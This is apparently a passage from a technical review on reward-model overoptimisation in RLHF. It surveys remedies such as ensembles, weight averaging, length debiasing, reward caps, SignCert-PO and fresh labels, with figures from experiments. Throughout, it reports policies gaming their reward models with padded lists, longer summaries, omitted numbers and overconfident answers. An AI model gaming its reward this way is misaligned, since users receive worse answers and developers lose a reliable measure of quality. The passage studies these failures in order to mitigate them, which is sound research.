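Even the more varied ensembles had faults that training could exploit. About 50% of the assistant's answers contained a list after training, compared with about 8% in the human data, and summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so a penalty for disagreement between members could not prevent them.

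Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose every model overrates long answers by 1 point and also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging four models reduces that standard deviation to 1, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.2, but the average still overrates long answers by 1 point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the best policy for the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

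Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training and scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that uses less compute because three output layers share one language model. Gold scores with this design were similar to those with three separate reward models.

### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pretrained language model, with slightly different settings, and averaged each parameter across the models instead of averaging their scores. This produces a single reward model, which avoids the extra computation of scoring each text with several. Averaging the parameters works only because the models' shared pretraining keeps them similar enough.

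Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain why averaging parameters could be better than averaging scores. Suppose 90% of training runs learn a useful feature and 20% learn a quirk of some mislabelled examples. Averaging scores weights the features in proportion to 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging parameters squares these numbers, because it scales each feature down once in each layer, so the weights are in proportion to 0.81 and 0.04. The useful feature then counts about 20 times as much as the quirk, instead of 4.5 times.

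In a summarisation experiment, the policy trained with an average of six reward models beat the policy trained with the best single one 79.4% of the time. The judge was a language model that had also labelled the training data. Averaging ten reward models delayed the fall in quality but did not raise the peak. The averaged model also did better than an ensemble, but one with only two members.

Weight averaging has the same main weakness as ensembles. Ramé and colleagues say that if every reward model relies on length, the average probably will too. Weight averaging also can't combine models with different pretraining, which was the most useful kind of variety in Eisenstein's experiments.

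### Removing a known bias

If developers know which feature a reward model overvalues, they can try to remove its influence on the reward. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two output layers, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two scores is trained to predict which response annotators preferred. An extra term in the loss rewards a strong correlation between the length score and the number of tokens, and penalises any correlation between the quality score and length. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

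This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At the same average length, policies trained this way also got better scores from AI judges than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. But where longer answers are better, removing the correlation also removes useful information.

Developers can also add training examples that break the link between an irrelevant feature and the preferred response. *RRM* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that this raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. The policy trained with DPO using the original reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 33.46% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 52.49% for the policy trained using the improved one.

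Even the best reward models remain biased despite these methods. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong models and found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found preferences for the styles of particular language models and for answers in a particular order.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each setting:

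| Average result | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made answers shorter, but more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the drop in accuracy probably did not come from lost knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the lack of hedging as confidence. The larger penalty takes almost 14 points off a 170-token answer, so a milder one might do less harm.

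Tests on a fixed set of responses can miss this kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. The correction also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when one reward model was used to pick the best of several answers to school mathematics problems.

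They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality. This holds even if the test includes each response's true reward, because a correction's effect depends on which responses the policy initially writes. They recommend optimising at least two different policies with the corrected reward, then measuring the responses' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their quality.

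None of the 30 published studies reviewed reported enough to meet this standard, though the corrections may still have worked. Twelve studies measured the quality of the resulting policies and found an improvement, but did not check whether other biases had grown.

### Stopping early, constraints and caps

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and limit how far a policy exploits it. The simplest way is to stop training before quality falls, which worked as well as a KL penalty in Gao's 2022 experiments. Predicted reward doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising even as quality falls. Developers can instead ask people to compare saved versions of the policy, or look for warning signs in the reward model. *InfoRM* (2024) introduces a reward model designed to discard information irrelevant to human preferences, and uses the compressed representation that remains to calculate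 an indicator of overoptimisation. Even perfectly timed stopping can only recover the best policy from that run, and another training method might produce a better one.

Setting a target for the reward can also limit exploitation. When a reward is a weighted sum of several attributes, a policy can make up for inaccurate answers by scoring higher on something easier, such as fluency. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constraining each attribute separately, at the point where a higher score no longer improves quality. Once an attribute reaches its target, the policy gains nothing by raising it further.

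*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. Developers train a policy without a KL penalty and record the predicted reward at which the gold score peaks. They then train another policy to reach that predicted reward while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. The algorithm increases the weight on the reward when the policy's predicted reward is below the target and reduces it when the predicted reward is above.

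In the earlier three-response example, true quality peaks when the average predicted rating is about 3.95. The policy that reaches this rating with the smallest KL divergence is the one that β = 0.75 gives. The constraint therefore sets the right β automatically, but only if the developer knows that 3.95 is the right target. Finding that target requires a measure of true quality, which developers usually lack.

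A cap on the reward is easier to apply. In the same example, a cap of 4 gives the bad response C, which has a predicted rating of 5, the same reward as the good response A. As β approaches zero, the policy produces A 98% of the time and C 2%, in proportion to how often the reference policy produced them. Average true quality is then 3.94, compared with 1.00 without the cap. Another option is to compress high scores gradually. If the reward is 1 / (1 + e^−score), raising the score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds 0.02.

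In the *ODIN* experiments, some caps on the reward score improved quality at the original length, but a cap of 1 could stop the policy from learning from better responses. The researchers found no simple rule for choosing the cap. A cap also doesn't affect bad responses that score below it.

### Ignoring updates that could easily reverse

If a reward model gives a bad response a positive advantage, training makes that response more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces SignCert-PO, which measures how easily the sign of each response's advantage could flip.

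As in GRPO, the method compares several responses to the same prompt, and it also uses the reward model's hidden state for each one. If the weights of the reward model's output layer change by a distance t, the advantage can change by at most t times the distance between the response's hidden state and the group's average hidden state. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

radius = size of the advantage ÷ distance from the average hidden state.

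The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of change to guard against. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.5, but their hidden states are at distances of 1 and 10 from the average, so their radii are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, and the advantages become 0.4 and −0.5. Training still reinforces the typical response but now discourages the unusual one. The researchers set ε separately for each batch so that the advantage changes sign for a chosen share of responses, which was 40% in one test.

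They compared SignCert-PO with several other remedies, using small Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the policy's response to a human-written one:

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
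| One reward model, no remedy beyond a KL penalty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and hardly slowed training. The improvement was large for the smallest policy but only 1.3 points for the largest policy trained on summaries. In the sixth setting, Qwen 1.5B trained on summaries, it did slightly worse than ordinary training and much worse than behaviour-supported regularisation, which makes the reward model itself more robust. The researchers tuned every method using the same judge that produced the final results, so all the figures may overstate how well the methods work.

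The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tests. Its models were smaller, to keep the total size comparable, and this may partly explain why Coste and colleagues got much better results with ensembles. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with one large reward model than with several small ones.

SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With β = 0.001, gold scores collapsed with or without the method. It also checks only whether a small change to the reward model would flip the sign. If a reward model consistently gives long answers much higher scores, the sign can be stable but wrong.

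### Fresh labels

A reward model's mistakes are easier to find once the policy exploits them. In the three-response example, 100 responses from the reference policy would include C about once, while 100 from the policy trained with β = 0.25 would include it about 52 times. If annotators rated those responses correctly and the developer retrained the reward model, the next policy would write A almost every time, and true quality would rise from 2.43 to nearly 4.

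Real policies can write many more responses, so each new reward model may have other mistakes that the policy can exploit. This may be why four rounds of relabelling did not end overoptimisation in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The best evidence that the approach also works with human labels is a controlled test by Bai and colleagues, in which crowd workers preferred the assistant trained on a mix of older and newer responses.

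This remedy is expensive because annotators have to judge new responses in every round. Developers can reduce the cost by requesting labels for responses that reward models score differently, but this would miss errors the models share. Fresh labels also don't correct annotators' own mistakes and can reinforce them.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes reusing old labels instead. The method gives more weight to responses that the policy has become more likely to write since annotators judged them, so a response that is now four times as likely counts four times as much.

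Reweighting is less useful when the policy has changed a lot, because a few examples can end up with most of the weight. Suppose one of 1,000 examples has a weight of 500 and each of the others has a weight of 0.5. The dataset is then worth only about four equally weighted examples, by a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Reweighting also cannot recover information about kinds of responses that annotators never saw.

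### Judges that write out their reasons

A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, so software has to extract a score or verdict from it. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and the training software dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

Other generative reward models give each response a number. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses against them, and combines the scores from several attempts. For example, four attempts might score one response 7, 8, 6 and 8, for a total of 29, and another 7, 7, 6 and 8, for a total of 28. Repeating the judgement reduces random errors and separates responses that would often get the same whole-number score from a single attempt. In Raychev's experiments, a majority vote over 5 or 16 reasoned verdicts improved accuracy only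 modestly.

A developer can also write the criteria into a rubric. For a question about a medicine, the rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for warning about an interaction and 1 for staying under 100 words. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria gets 6 out of 9. A rubric makes the score easier to explain and change, but the policy earns no reward for a quality the rubric leaves out.

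In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to apply principles it had not seen before. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. Given a principle, a prompt and a group of responses, the model writes its reasoning, scores each response and ranks them. During training, it lost more reward for ranking two responses in the wrong order when they differed greatly in quality than when they were similar in quality. With a suitable principle, it matched or beat the best earlier results on an existing benchmark without new preference labels. The researchers also used it to train an assistant guided only by written principles, and report that the assistant became safer and more helpful.

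Yu and colleagues' own benchmark is weaker evidence that the model applies principles as people would. Four large language models produced the rankings that the benchmark treats as correct, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that two human annotators both accepted. The annotators agreed 89% of the time (κ = 0.57) on whether a ranking was valid. But accepting a ranking is easier than producing one, and people ranking the responses from scratch might have ordered them differently. Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey that the policy can pick up the judge's blind spots.

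A more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. Training raised the accuracy of Raychev's 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Yet policies trained with reasoning judges peaked an average of 126 Elo points below those trained with the less accurate verdict-only judges. In five of the eight comparisons, the difference was too large for sampling error in the matches to explain.

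One judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the later version trained a worse policy. Larger differences in accuracy still mattered. Among judges that gave only a verdict, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter judge trained a policy whose rating peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the policy trained by the same judge without fine-tuning. Larger judges also helped. On a separate rating scale, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of the same size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. All these ratings come from the gold judge, which was itself a verdict-only model and may have favoured policies trained by similar judges.
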